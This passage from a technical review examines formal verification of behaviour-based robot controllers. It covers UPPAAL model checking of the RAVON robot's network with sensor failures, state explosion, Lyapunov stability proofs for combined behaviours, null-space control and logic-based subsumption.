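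UPPAAL joins automata through named channels. An edge marked `c!` sends on channel *c*, an edge marked `c?` receives, and the two automata take those steps together. If behaviour B0 stimulates behaviour B1, Kiekbusch's software gives the sending edge in B0's activity automaton and the receiving edge in B1's stimulation automaton the same channel name, `B0_a_changed`, so B1 becomes stimulated when B0 becomes active. The software generates the whole model from the robot's network this way, so a team that adds a layer can regenerate the model instead of redrawing it by hand.

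### Obstacles and broken sensors

So far the model contains only software. A behaviour that should slow the robot near obstacles becomes active at random, because the model has no obstacles. A proof about this model would also hold for a robot whose laser scanner was unplugged or connected to the wrong behaviour. Kiekbusch, Armbrust and Berns (2016), in *Formal Verification of Behaviour Networks Including Hardware Failures*, note that verifiers often neglect sensor failures and assume perfect sensing.

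Kiekbusch therefore adds further automata for the surroundings and the sensors:

| Automaton | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Where there are obstacles around the robot |
| Real sensor | A device such as a laser scanner, which may work, miss obstacles or report obstacles that aren't there |
| Virtual sensor | Software that extracts readings for one area around the robot; when it fails, it reports the opposite of the truth |
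| Sensor failure | A switch from working to failed at any moment, with recovery as an option |

The user describes the scenario with keywords such as "front", which the software translates into a list marking each of ten areas around RAVON as occupied or clear. A change in the scenario passes to the real sensors, then to the virtual sensors, and then to the behaviours that react to obstacles, which Kiekbusch calls safety behaviours. In the new model, an activated safety behaviour becomes active when its virtual sensor reports an obstacle, rather than at random, as before.

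The activity automaton of a safety behaviour also has a new location, `Triggered_but_not_Activated`, for when a sensor has reported an obstacle but the behaviour is switched off. Kiekbusch writes that a robot should never reach this location. A docking layer that mutes obstacle avoidance while a child sits in front of the dock would put the avoidance behaviour there. An engineer could therefore search for muting by checking whether any run reaches this location for each safety behaviour.

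One of her requirements was that the behaviour combining RAVON's front slow-down commands must be active when there is an obstacle in front. The query was

`E<> F_Fast_Front_Slow_Down_a_value==0 && scenario_now.obstacle_front && !Processing()`

The last term excludes states in which a signal is still travelling between automata. UPPAAL found a violation, and its trace showed that a failure anywhere in the sensor chain could cause one. Kiekbusch then excluded failures step by step, for example by requiring that the 2D laser scanner and one of its virtual sensors work. Repeating the query with different conditions shows which failures the network tolerates, which is more useful to a safety engineer than a single yes or no.

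### Thirteen behaviours, 200 gigabytes

The number of states grows much faster than the network, a problem known as state explosion. Kiekbusch measured this by checking the same query on two parts of RAVON's safety layer. The smaller part had four behaviours: three safety behaviours for the left, centre and right, and a fusion behaviour that combines them. UPPAAL explored its 13,371 states, including those of its sensors, in seconds with about 40 MB of memory. The larger part had three such groups and one more fusion behaviour, 13 behaviours in all. It had about 876 million states and took 6.6 hours and more than 200 GB to check.

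Tripling the network multiplied the number of states by about 65,000, because each state of one group can occur with many states of the others. Thirteen behaviours are about 3 percent of the more than 400 in RAVON's network.

Inhibition adds to the problem because the automaton that records which behaviours are inhibiting a given one needs 2ⁿ + 2*n* locations for *n* inhibitors. That is eight locations for two inhibitors and 1,044 for ten. The behaviours that many others can override therefore need the largest of these automata, and they are also the ones a certifier most needs to check.

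Omitting the target-rating automata wherever no other behaviour used their output cut memory use from about 200 GB to about 60 GB. Removing the sensors' ability to recover from failures made little difference.

### Slicing and abstraction

Slicing removes the parts of a network that cannot affect the answer to a query. The software starts from the behaviours named in the query, follows the connections backwards, and keeps only the behaviours that can influence them, directly or through others. This suits a layered controller because the slice keeps every behaviour that can inhibit the one under examination.

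For the front slow-down requirement, slicing reduced RAVON's full-speed safety network from 112 components to 14, which is still about the size of the network that took 200 GB. Kiekbusch then tried a broader requirement on the same network, which she now counted as 118 components. The full network was too large for a computer with about 120 GB of memory. Slicing reduced it to 32 components, and UPPAAL found a violation in which every sensor failed. When she excluded the failure of one sensor, the computer ran out of memory again.

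Abstraction replaces a detailed part of the model with a simpler one that allows at least the same behaviour. Kiekbusch's example merges a traffic light's yellow and green states into one state, "go". If cars cannot collide in the simplified model, they cannot collide in the original. But the simplified light can stay on "go" forever, so the checker wrongly reports that it may never turn red. When a counterexample comes only from the simplification, the engineer restores some of the detail and runs the check again.

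In an iB2C network, developers already pack related behaviours into groups. Kiekbusch folded each group into one behaviour that could be active or inactive at will, which left three folded groups and two fusion behaviours. UPPAAL showed that the slow-down command was active if any one of the groups was. She then unfolded the groups one at a time:

- The right-hand group never became active for an obstacle in front unless a sensor raised a false alarm. One of its subgroups could not become active at all because its input was not connected to anything. Kiekbusch does not say whether this was deliberate.
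- The left-hand group gave similar results.
- The front group always became active if the 3D laser scanner and one of its virtual sensors were working.

She concluded that, under those conditions, the slow-down behaviour is always active when there is an obstacle in front. Each of these checks needed little memory and time.

This is an achievement, but it verifies only one requirement in one of RAVON's three driving modes, not the whole network, and an engineer had to choose each group to unfold and write the next query. Kiekbusch also notes that checking a group separately is valid only if nothing outside the group influences it. Such influence is normal in a subsumption architecture, so somebody has to check this condition for every group.

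Kiekbusch also proposed combining model checking with the fault trees she had drawn for RAVON. Her template gives each behaviour a possible wiring fault, and the analyst can delete this event if the checker shows that the behaviour can become active and inactive as intended when obstacles are present. A counterexample involving a failed sensor can reveal an event missing from the tree. Other researchers have done the reverse, turning minimal cut sets into queries for the model checker, which seems a good way to choose what to check when a network is too large to check completely.

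### What a "no violation" answer covers

Rounding every signal to 0 or 1 can hide a dangerous state. Suppose an obstacle is still some distance away, and a slow-down behaviour has an activity of 0.4. It inhibits the behaviour that passes on the original driving command, reducing that behaviour's activation to 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6. If the inhibited behaviour uses all its activation, the fusion behaviour compares 0.6 with 0.4 and passes on the original command. The robot doesn't slow down until the slow-down behaviour's activity exceeds 0.5.

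In the rounded model, the same slow-down behaviour is active, so it inhibits the original command completely and the checker finds no violation. Whether RAVON ever enters such a state depends on code that the model omits. Kiekbusch acknowledges that on-off signals cannot capture how fusion behaviours combine data, and that finer steps would enlarge the state space further.

The result also depends on the scenario. "Obstacle in front" marks all four of RAVON's front areas as occupied, so every front safety behaviour has something to detect and one working virtual sensor is enough. A thin post might occupy only the centre area, in which case the left and right sensors would correctly report nothing and the robot would rely on the centre one. Verification would cover this case only if someone thought to add a second scenario for it.

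A query can also fail to express its requirement. The broader RAVON requirement was that, with an obstacle in front, the slow-down behaviour must be active and the behaviour passing on the original command must be inactive. This is violated if slow-down is inactive or the other behaviour is active. The query printed in the thesis looks only for a state in which both are inactive. Even if UPPAAL had found no such state, the original command could still have been reaching the motors. This may be a slip in the text, but the queries for the unfolded groups check only slow-down. Tools that help engineers write queries, such as the one Kiekbusch added to her group's software, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

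Kiekbusch's automata also don't model time. UPPAAL supports clocks, but her list of the automata's variables includes none, so her results establish which behaviours become active but not how soon.

For the hospital robot, these limits affect the four parts of claim D differently.

| Part of claim D | Would a proof on an on-off network model cover it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocks Stop's command | Yes for complete blocking by a wire | Timers and partial inhibition |
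| The robot is within its speed limit when Stop takes control | No | Speed and distance |
| Stop reacts in time | No | Clocks and the load on the computer |
| The next behaviour does not drive into a person when Stop lets go | Partly | Movement of the person and the robot |

The model also omits the motors and brakes, and Kiekbusch names them as the next thing to add.

An engineer can test a counterexample by trying the reported steps on the robot to see whether the failure occurs, so it requires less trust in the model than a proof does. Model checking is therefore useful for finding mistakes even when the model is too crude to support a safety claim.

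### Adding speed and distance

Ropertz, who also worked on iB2C at Kaiserslautern, used a separate method for the code inside a behaviour. *Design and Analysis of Behavior-Based Systems using Formal Techniques* (Ropertz, 2019) models control algorithms as hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. A hybrid model can include a robot's speed and its distance from a wall, so it can represent a region of validity.

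Ropertz tried to prevent faults in the network instead of searching for them afterwards. Developers have to specify the external conditions and the priorities among competing behaviours, and software can then generate the network's structure from the specification. The software can also derive a specification from a network, which can help the developer notice a missing or wrong connection.

The on-off model is better suited to checking the order of steps in a task. In *Design and Verification of Behaviour-Based Systems Realising Task Sequences*, Armbrust (2015) described tasks as Moore machines, state machines whose output depends only on the current state. Software converts each machine into a behaviour network, and UPPAAL checks the result together with any parts that developers built by hand. Armbrust applied the method to an autonomous bucket excavator, and Armbrust, Kiekbusch and colleagues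 partly automated the checking for the same application in *Tool-Assisted Verification of Behaviour Networks*. Rounding the signals probably loses little here, because whether an excavator can empty its bucket before lifting it is a yes-or-no question.

Gu (2020), in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*, treated mission planning and collision avoidance separately for driverless wheel loaders. For mission planning, Gu used timed automata in UPPAAL with a simplified map. For collision avoidance, Gu used hybrid automata and statistical model checking, in which a program simulates many random runs and estimates how often a requirement holds. This avoids storing every state, but the result is an estimate. If the simulation is accurate, about 3,000 runs without a collision give 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in a collision.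 Showing that the collision rate is lower than that takes proportionally more runs.

### Process algebra

A process algebra is a notation for describing and reasoning about programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. Brooks's modules seem well suited to this kind of description, and the programming language occam-pi derives from one process algebra, CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes). In *Process-oriented subsumption architectures in swarm robotic systems*, Posso, Sampson and colleagues extended the occam-pi approach of Simpson and colleagues to robots that search for and collect items, because nobody had shown that it worked for more complex tasks. These projects demonstrate programming methods, but a working program in a CSP-based language is not itself a proof of correctness.

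A CSP proof about such a controller would also not automatically apply to Brooks's original design. An occam-pi channel delivers every message, but the sender waits until the receiver is ready, so two processes can wait for each other forever. Brooks's modules send without waiting, so they cannot deadlock simply by sending messages, but their wires can lose messages, including commands.

Lyons and colleagues (2015) used process algebra for verification without exploring states. According to Kiekbusch, their software converts a behaviour-based program into equations over its variables and calculates the probability that a mission will meet its performance criteria. They expected the method to transfer easily to other behaviour-based architectures but not to other kinds of robot control, because it relies on the modular structure of behaviour-based programs. The probability of completing a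 mission is useful to an operator, but the safety case needs a separate claim about harm.

### Running the model itself

A generated model can still differ from the program that controls the robot. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) reduced this gap by using the model to run their robot, a rover named Dala. Dala has modules for jobs such as laser scanning, avoiding obstacles and driving the wheels, with a planning level above them.

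A tool translates the rover's modules into a model in BIP, a framework that separately describes components, their interactions and the priorities between those interactions. The engineers then add safety rules, for example that the rover must not move while it is communicating. The BIP engine executes the model and permits only steps that satisfy the rules, so the rover follows them even if a program at the planning level has a bug.

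Too many rules can leave the robot with no permitted step. Suppose one rule forbids driving while the antenna is transmitting, and another forbids ending a transmission until the rover has reached higher ground. A rover that starts transmitting in a valley can then neither drive nor stop transmitting. Bensalem and colleagues used the D-Finder tool to look for such deadlocks before running the robot. They proved that a substantial part of the model was free of them and reported how they dealt with those they found. The BIP version runs more slowly than the original software, but they judged it practical on real robots.

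The LAAS method strengthens the evidence about arbitration, but it does not verify the C and C++ code inside the modules. It can guarantee that the rover stays still while transmitting, but not that the obstacle-avoidance module calculates a speed that avoids rocks. Other methods have to check each module's calculations.

Other researchers generate the controller from requirements written in temporal logic, the kind of notation that UPPAAL's queries use. The software looks for a controller that satisfies the formulas whatever the surroundings do. If one exists, engineers call the formulas realizable, but the formulas may still not express what the engineer wanted. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the auditing of robot supervisors produced this way. Generating controllers this way also suffers from state explosion. Kiekbusch describes a small road scenario in which the designers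 had to limit planning to the near future and recalculate as the car moved.

### ROS 2 and timing

Work on ROS 2 has begun to add the missing clocks. A ROS 2 program consists largely of callbacks, pieces of code that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. A component called the executor decides which callback runs next. If an obstacle-stop callback has to wait for a slow map update, the robot brakes late even though every priority is correct. The same thing happened to the wheeled robot whose new layer tripled Stop's reaction time.

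According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), Dust and colleagues built reusable UPPAAL templates for callbacks, communication channels and executors. An engineer can use them to check how long a callback may wait and whether messages can overflow a buffer. Later templates cover executors that run several callbacks at once and can be interrupted by the operating system. These checks provide the sort of evidence that the third part of claim D needs, but the engineer must still supply a trustworthy limit on each callback's running time.

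Three projects more recent than the RAVON work apply other forms of model checking to robots, but none verifies a complete subsumption controller. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) uses a modelling language for components that exchange timed messages, and *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to ROS 2 systems. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) applies model checking to planning by a reactive robot.

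A team that updates ROS 2 may also have to repeat its timing proof, even if it hasn't changed its own code. Dust and colleagues needed two versions of their template for the simplest executor, because early releases of ROS 2 checked timers continuously and later ones check them only at certain points. The same robot program can therefore have different delays under different releases.

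## Can stability proofs for single behaviours be combined?

Kiekbusch's on-off models leave out speed and distance, which decide whether a robot can stop in time. Stability proofs, an older method from control engineering, cover both. A stability proof shows that a machine starting anywhere in some region will settle at its goal and stay there. In general, having such a proof for every behaviour in a layered robot does not guarantee that the whole robot is stable, and several researchers have looked for extra conditions under which it would.

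### A marble in a bowl

A marble rolling down the side of a bowl of honey keeps losing height until it reaches the lowest point. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a method in 1892. The engineer describes the machine's state by a list of numbers *x*, with *x* = 0 at the goal, and looks for a function *V*(*x*) that, like the marble's height, is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If *V* falls along every path the machine can take near the goal, the machine reaches the goal. The engineer can show this without solving the equations of motion.

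The theory distinguishes three cases:

- **Marginal stability.** For every distance *R*, however small, there is a distance *r* such that a machine starting within *r* of the goal never gets further than *R* from it.
- **Asymptotic stability.** The same holds, and the distance to the goal also shrinks to zero.
- **Instability.** The machine is not even marginally stable.

In their method for subsumption controllers, Harper and Winfield equate liveness with asymptotic stability at the goal and safety with instability at the hazard. The robot should move away from the hazard as reliably as it approaches the goal.

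The liveness half works well, and it also includes a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, "never further than *R*". The safety half is weaker, because Lyapunov instability requires only that some paths lead away from a point. A marble on a saddle can roll down from the raised front towards the centre before it drops off the side, and the centre is still an unstable point. Harper and Winfield mean something stronger, that every path leaves the neighbourhood of the hazard for good, but a robot that hits a person and then drives away also meets that condition. A certifier needs a minimum distance from the hazard that the robot never crosses. Harper and Winfield listed a theorem of that kind as future work.

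### Two stable behaviours that diverge together

Liu and Liberzon (2019), in *Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Systems with Inputs*, use a textbook pair of systems that shows why proofs do not simply add up. Each one controls the same two numbers, and a dot marks a rate of change:

A: ẋ₁ = −0.1*x*₁ − *x*₂, ẋ₂ = 2*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂

B: ẋ₁ = −0.1*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, ẋ₂ = *x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂

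Under A or B alone, the state spirals in to zero, losing about 36 percent of its distance from the goal on each full turn. But the spirals are stretched, A's along the *x*₂ axis and B's along the *x*₁ axis. If A runs for a quarter turn from *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, the state reaches the *x*₂ axis at 1.27. B then takes it to the *x*₁ axis at −1.60 in another quarter turn. If this switching continues, the distance grows more than two and a half times on every full turn.

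A priority rule could easily produce this switching. If B sends commands all the time and A overrides it whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign, the robot becomes unstable, even though each behaviour has a valid stability proof.

There are two standard ways to avoid this problem. The first is to find a single function *V* that falls under both behaviours, because then no pattern of switching can make it rise. Liu and Liberzon note that A and B have no such function, and behaviours with different goals usually won't either. The second is to change gradually from one behaviour to the other. They prove that a smooth mixture of A and B is stable if the mix varies slowly enough, even with outside disturbances. A subsumption architecture switches whenever a sensor reading triggers it, so a designer who relies on gradual change has to enforce it.

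### Momentum and the second-order theorem

Harper and Winfield started from a different problem. Motors produce force, and force changes velocity only gradually. Without the honey in the bowl, the marble rolls through the bottom and up the other side, so its height rises for a while even though it will eventually settle. Height therefore fails Lyapunov's test, and the engineer has to find a better function, such as energy.

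Their second-order theorem lets *V* rise for a while, provided that its rise is slowing down fast enough. At every moment, one of these must hold:

- *V* is falling, or
- *V* is rising at less than some maximum rate, and that rate is itself dropping by at least a fixed amount each second.

The worst case starts at the maximum rate with the weakest permitted deceleration. If *V* starts at *V*₀, the highest value it can reach is

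*V*max = *V*₀ + (maximum rate)² / (2 × |deceleration|)

With *V*₀ = 1, an initial rate of 2 and a deceleration of 4, *V* stops rising after half a second, at 1 + 2²/(2 × 4) = 1.5. This is the braking-distance formula with *V* in place of distance and no reaction time.

The theorem also fits Connell's silent modules. A behaviour designed this way needs to send a command only while *V*, measured from its own goal, is not falling, so it stays silent while lower layers happen to carry the robot towards that goal. For example, a behaviour whose goal is to bring the robot to its charger sends nothing until wandering stops taking the robot closer. This rule would also exclude the runaway pair above, in which A falls silent just when B is driving the state away from A's goal, as measured by A's *V*.

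### Stability or a bounded excursion?

The proof in Harper and Winfield's appendix establishes the bound, but marginal stability requires more: for every limit *R*, starting close enough to the goal must keep *V* below *R*. Suppose *R* is 0.1. With a rate of 2 and a deceleration of 4, the formula allows *V* to rise by 0.5 wherever the robot starts, even exactly at the goal. The bound would have to shrink as the robot starts closer to the goal, which means limiting the starting speed as well.

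The theorem does give true stability for a machine that obeys smooth equations, but only because Lyapunov's original theorem already covers that case. Nothing moves or accelerates at the goal, so the deceleration of *V* is nearly zero close to the goal and cannot be 4. The condition that lets *V* rise is therefore never met there, and *V* must already be falling, as Lyapunov's theorem requires. Butz (1969), whom Harper and Winfield do not cite, had called a plausible test using only the first two derivatives of *V* "vacuous" in *Higher order derivatives of Liapunov functions*. Meigoli and Nikravesh (2012) explain in *Stability analysis of nonlinear systems using higher order derivatives of Lyapunov function candidates* that this is because such conditions imply that *V* already falls in some region around the goal.

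Switches cause a different problem. Suppose a cart is 1 m from its goal and moving away at 2 m/s, and let *V* be its distance from the goal. Its homing behaviour brakes at 4 m/s², so it stops at 1.5 m, as the bound predicts. When the cart begins to return, *V* falls and the homing behaviour switches off. But a lower behaviour is pushing the cart away at 1 m/s², which cancels the return and switches the homing behaviour back on. The cart then jitters at 1.5 m indefinitely. It meets one of the theorem's two conditions at every moment but never reaches the goal.

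The counterexample is consistent with the theorem, because the proof assumes that the acceleration of *V* is continuous. A suppression switch makes it jump, so the proof does not cover suppression, the mechanism it is supposed to describe. A designer could fix the cart by keeping the homing behaviour active until the cart is approaching at, say, 0.2 m/s.

Only the bound on the excursion still holds, but it is useful. A claim that *V* never exceeds 1.5 helps an engineer show that a robot stays inside a region of validity.

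Harper and Winfield hoped that third-order theorems would give smoother motion and deal with slow actuators. Butz had already shown that a candidate function can prove asymptotic stability if a weighted sum of its first three derivatives is always negative, and Meigoli and Nikravesh extended this to any number of derivatives. But Ahmadi and Parrilo (2011), in *On Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions*, proved that whenever such a condition establishes stability, one can build an ordinary Lyapunov function from that function and its derivatives. Higher-order conditions can still make the search for a proof easier. In their three-variable example, searching directly for an ordinary function of the required complexity would have added 68 unknowns.

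### Giving priority to the quieter module

Every time a higher module takes over, it disturbs the module below. Harper and Winfield rely on a known result called total stability. Under this result, a system with a strong enough form of asymptotic stability stays near its goal when disturbances are small and bounded, although it may no longer settle exactly at it. Their method therefore tries to keep the disturbances small.

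Their Diminishing Activity Principle gives priority to the module that is active for less of the time. They define interference as the share of a module's activity that the module above it cuts off, and they prove that this ordering minimises it. The proof treats the two modules' active periods as unrelated. Take a busy module that is active 75 percent of the time and a quiet one that is active 12.5 percent of the time:

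| Which module has priority | Loss if their timing is unrelated | Loss if the quiet module acts only when the busy one does |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet module | Busy module loses 12.5% | Busy module loses 16.7% |
| Busy module | Quiet module loses 75% | Quiet module loses 100% |

The recommended order does better in both columns, so the principle still holds when one event triggers both modules. But a percentage doesn't show which moments the lower module loses. Suppose the busy module avoids obstacles, mostly furniture, and the quiet one approaches and greets people. A person's arrival triggers both, and greeting always takes priority. Avoidance loses only a sixth of its activity, but that sixth includes every encounter with a person.

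The losses also build up. Harper and Winfield illustrate their standard design with four modules that are active 75, 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of the time, from lowest to highest. If the modules activate independently, the lowest one controls the robot for about 33 percent of the time it is active (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875).

The principle does not account for how strongly a module acts. A module active for one second an hour can do more damage than one that makes gentle corrections all day. How often a module is active also depends on the surroundings, so an order worked out in an empty building may be wrong in a crowded one.

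### Protection modules

To handle the hard pushes, Harper and Winfield add protection modules alongside the achievement modules, which do the robot's tasks. Each protection module guards the region of validity of one achievement module and overrides the main system when a higher layer is about to take the robot outside it. For the wheeled robot whose new delivery layer drove at 1.5 m/s, a protection module for Stop would hold the speed below 1.23 m/s, whatever the delivery layer commanded.

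Protection modules are prioritised in the opposite order to achievement modules. A delivery behaviour can override wandering, but wandering's protection module overrides delivery's. Higher layers use what the lower ones do, so a designer must secure the lower layers first. This ordering reconciles the rule that higher layers win with the requirement that obstacle avoidance must not fail, and does so more explicitly than Brooks did.

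A protection module has to act before the robot reaches the limit, because momentum will carry the robot further. Rearranging the earlier bound gives the margin. Suppose the achievement module's design is valid up to *V* = 1.5, *V* can rise at 2 per second, and the protection module can reduce that rate by 4 per second each second. *V* can then rise by another 0.5 before it stops, so the protection module must step in at *V* = 1.

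Two protection modules can still issue conflicting commands. In a slow, low-flying aircraft, the module that protects airspeed may command the nose down while the one that protects height commands it up. The reversed priorities determine which command takes effect, but they don't guarantee that the aircraft survives. That also requires a proof that there is always a command that satisfies all the limits at once.

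There is also no proof that the protection modules work. They are meant to keep the robot out of certain states, but the theory did not yet have a theorem for proving this kind of safety property. Barrier functions, which engineers now use in runtime monitors, are one way to supply such a proof. The composition argument therefore has to assume that the protection modules work. Under that assumption, each achievement module always starts from a state its own proof covers.

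### A simulated Cessna

Harper's 2004 thesis, *A Rational Methodology for Designing Behaviour Based Systems for Safety Related Applications*, tested the theory on a simulated inverted pendulum and a simulated aircraft. The journal paper reports the aircraft experiment, which used aerodynamic data for a Cessna 182, a light single-engined aeroplane.

The aircraft had to fly straight and level at 67 m/s (about 130 knots) without slipping sideways. The lower of the controller's two layers controlled velocity and was always active, so under the Diminishing Activity Principle it had to have the lowest priority. The upper layer controlled attitude, meaning the direction of the nose and the tilt of the wings, and acted only when the second-order theorem required a correction. Protection modules enforced the limits of both layers.

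The engineers designed modules using a procedure that Harper and Winfield had proposed in an earlier paper, Direct Lyapunov Design. They chose *V* first, whereas designers usually write a controller and then search for a *V* that proves it stable. They then laid a grid of points over the states and picked for each point the command that made *V* decelerate hardest. The result is a lookup table, which simple hardware can run without any memory.

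The simulation runs started from a variety of conditions. Every attitude path ended in a small region around level flight, though some first headed away from it and then turned back, as the second-order theorem allows. The velocities approached their targets smoothly but became very noisy close to them. Harper and Winfield suggest that this happened because the velocity modules were always active and responded to every small disturbance from the other modules, while the attitude modules were often inactive.

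This is encouraging, but the result falls short of their conclusion by their own definitions. They defined liveness as asymptotic stability, but report that the whole system achieved only marginal stability because the modules interfered with one another. A certifier would want a proved limit on the size of the region the system stays within, since an aircraft that stays within half a degree of level is fine but one that stays only within twenty degrees is not. Total stability guarantees only that some such region exists if the disturbances are small enough.

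Harper and Winfield acknowledge three other limits. *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, a conference paper from the same year, describes the methodology in its abstract as proving safety properties, but this experiment proves none.

The procedure checks stability only at the grid points and infers it between them. A module with six inputs and ten grid values for each has a million points, and even these leave gaps. An engineer could close the gaps by calculating how quickly the deceleration of *V* can change from one point to the next, but the procedure does not include this step. Harper and Winfield say that the procedure is not completely satisfactory for safety-critical use as it stands.

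They also assumed that actuators respond instantly. In the numerical example, a lag of a quarter of a second would delay braking and let *V* peak at 2.0 instead of 1.5. The aircraft would then be outside the region the engineers had designed the table for.

The university's page for Harper and Winfield's article also lists later work on robots that share space with people, including *Building safer robots* (2012) and a 2010 paper on behavioural suppression in personal robots.

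### Removing the part that conflicts

Harper and Winfield's theory covers controllers in which one command replaces another. Null-space behavioural control, developed at the University of Cassino in Italy, combines commands while preserving their order of priority. *Connectivity maintenance by robotic Mobile Ad-hoc NETwork* (2013) explains that the controller calculates each task's velocity as if that task were alone, then removes the components that would disturb a higher-priority task.

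Suppose an obstacle lies east of a robot, and avoidance commands 0.3 m/s to the west. Goal-seeking commands 0.4 m/s to the east and 0.3 m/s to the north. An override would discard the goal-seeking command. A plain sum would move the robot east at 0.1 m/s, towards the obstacle. Null-space control removes only the eastward part of the goal-seeking command, so the robot moves west at 0.3 m/s, as avoidance commanded, and north at 0.3 m/s.

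In general, if *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the velocities for three tasks in order of priority, the robot's velocity is

*v* = *v*₁ + *N*₁*v*₂ + *N*₁₂*v*₃

Here the matrix *N*₁ removes all velocity components that affect task 1, and *N*₁₂ removes all those that affect task 1 or task 2. The first is *N*₁ = *I* − *J*†*J*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *J* converts the robot's velocity into the rate of change of task 1's variable, such as the distance to the obstacle. *J*† is the pseudoinverse of *J*, a substitute for an inverse when *J* is not square.

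*Stability analysis for the Null-Space-based Behavioral control for multi-robot systems* (Antonelli, Arrichiello and Chiaverini, 2008) gives a condition under which all the tasks succeed together. Each new task must be independent of the tasks above it, meaning that it controls something they leave free. An engineer can check this from the task formulas without simulation, and it is the closest result here to a rule for combining proofs. An earlier version of the method, which removes conflicts with one higher task at a time, needs stricter conditions for three tasks and has no simple rule for more than three.

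Their proof takes *V* as half the sum of the squared task errors, but the step from independent tasks to a steadily falling *V* is invalid. Suppose a robot's task 1 is to reach a given position along an east–west line, and task 2 is to reach one along a line ten degrees off it. The tasks are independent, but with equal gains of 1 per second and errors of 1 m and −5 m, *V* is 13 and rising at about 3.2 per second. The errors still die out, because task 2 does not affect task 1, and nothing disturbs task 2 once task 1 has settled. Raising the gain of task 2 to more than about eight times that of task 1 makes *V* fall steadily. The proof's conclusion of stability therefore holds in this example, but a robot can get further from its targets before it gets closer, and a safety case would need a limit on how much further.

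The method works best when there are many degrees of freedom to divide among the tasks. In one mission, six robots on a flat floor surround a target, with 12 degrees of freedom between them. Centring the team on the target uses two, putting every robot on a circle uses six, and spacing the robots evenly uses one. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) states that once compatible tasks have used up all the degrees of freedom, any further task contributes nothing. This failure is silent because the lowest-priority task keeps calculating commands.

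A robot on a floor has two degrees of freedom, and reaching a target point uses both. Keeping a set distance from an obstacle needs a third, so this basic pair of behaviours fails the independence condition. Robots get round this by turning on avoidance only near obstacles, but the 2008 proof assumes a fixed list of tasks, and switching brings back the problem of the two spirals.

As *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (2022) points out, the projection also works separately in each state and ignores long-term consequences, so the robot can avoid every collision and still do its task badly. A robot inside a U-shaped wall, with its target on the far side, may slide along the wall into a corner and stay there.

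Later work relaxes some of the idealised assumptions. *Distributed Formation Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2020) combines formation-keeping with avoiding moving obstacles so that the errors vanish within a fixed time, which turns a liveness property into a deadline. In *The Null-Space-based Behavioral Control for Mobile Robots with Velocity Actuator Saturations*, Arrichiello and Chiaverini (2010) account for the motors' top speed, which is more realistic than assuming instant response. They tested the controller in simulation and on real robots, with six robots escorting a target and with one robot driving to a target past an obstacle.

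## Do stricter rules for combining behaviours make verification easier?

In a subsumption architecture, a designer may connect almost any behaviour to any other, so an analyst has to consider almost every combination. Some researchers have kept Brooks's idea of priority but restricted how one behaviour may override another. These restrictions make it much easier to determine which behaviour controls the robot and limit what an engineer must recheck after a change. The engineer still has to show that each behaviour takes control in a state it can handle.

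### Layers made of logic

In *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture*, Amir and Maynard-Reid (1999) replaced the state machines in each of Brooks's layers with a set of sentences in first-order logic, a formal language for claims such as "every object within half a metre is an obstacle". Each layer has its own theorem prover, which derives conclusions from the layer's sentences and inputs.

Lower layers use default assumptions, which hold until new information conflicts with them. A higher layer overrides a lower one by sending it a new conclusion. The lower layer then drops any default that conflicts with it and recomputes its own conclusions.

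The defaults come from circumscription, a rule under which as few things as possible have a given property. If *A*(*P*) is a layer's theory about the property *P*, its circumscription is

*A*(*P*) ∧ ¬∃*p* [*A*(*p*) ∧ *p* < *P*]

where *p* < *P* means that *p* applies to some, but not all, of the things *P* applies to, and to nothing else. The second half rules out any smaller set that would also satisfy the theory.

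Suppose *P* means "is an obstacle" and the sonars have detected only a chair on the right. The layer concludes that the chair is the only obstacle, so the left is clear. If a map layer above then sends the sentence "there is a glass wall on the left", the smallest possible set of obstacles contains both the chair and the wall, and the lower layer no longer concludes that the left is clear. In Brooks's scheme, the map layer would have replaced the steering command, and the lower layer would have no record of the glass.

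This design has a safety advantage. A higher layer can cancel only conclusions that depend on defaults, since in ordinary logic adding a sentence never removes a conclusion. If the designer derives "halt when something is within 20 centimetres" without using a default, no higher layer can cancel it. In Brooks's robot, the halt signal was protected from cancellation only because nobody had connected a suppressor to it.

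Contradictions are the weak point, because any conclusion follows from contradictory sentences. In a panel discussion published as *Commonsense and Embodied Agents* (Shapiro, Amir and colleagues, 2001), Amir noted that the layers have very different views of the world, which may be inconsistent, and asked whether designers should worry about this. Anyone writing a safety case would have to, because a layer that received two conflicting messages could derive both "halt" and "drive on".

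Amir's robot, LiSA, was a wheeled Nomad 200. Its five layers ran in parallel and exchanged sentences over network connections. It avoided obstacles and found its way around an office, and in simulation it also used the lifts. In the journal version of *Logic-based subsumption architecture*, Amir and Maynard-Zhang (2004) reported several experiments and judged that theorem provers for full first-order logic are a feasible way to control a robot.

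Feasibility is a modest result for safety, because a certifier would want a limit on how long a proof can take, and first-order logic has no general limit. Amir told the panel that the choice of reasoning strategy dramatically affected proof time, and that unreliable sonars could require extra reasoning. Another panellist, Henrik Grosskreutz, thought specialised non-logical methods were better for collision avoidance. Amir also pointed out that a proof of "Move(X,Y)" might mean either that the robot will move there or that it should. A safety property has to describe what the robot will do, which depends on the motors as well as the logic.

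### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a simpler and far more widely used way to define what priority means. The behaviours are the leaves, and the nodes above them determine which leaf acts. Game programmers developed the method for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted it. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) explains it for robots.

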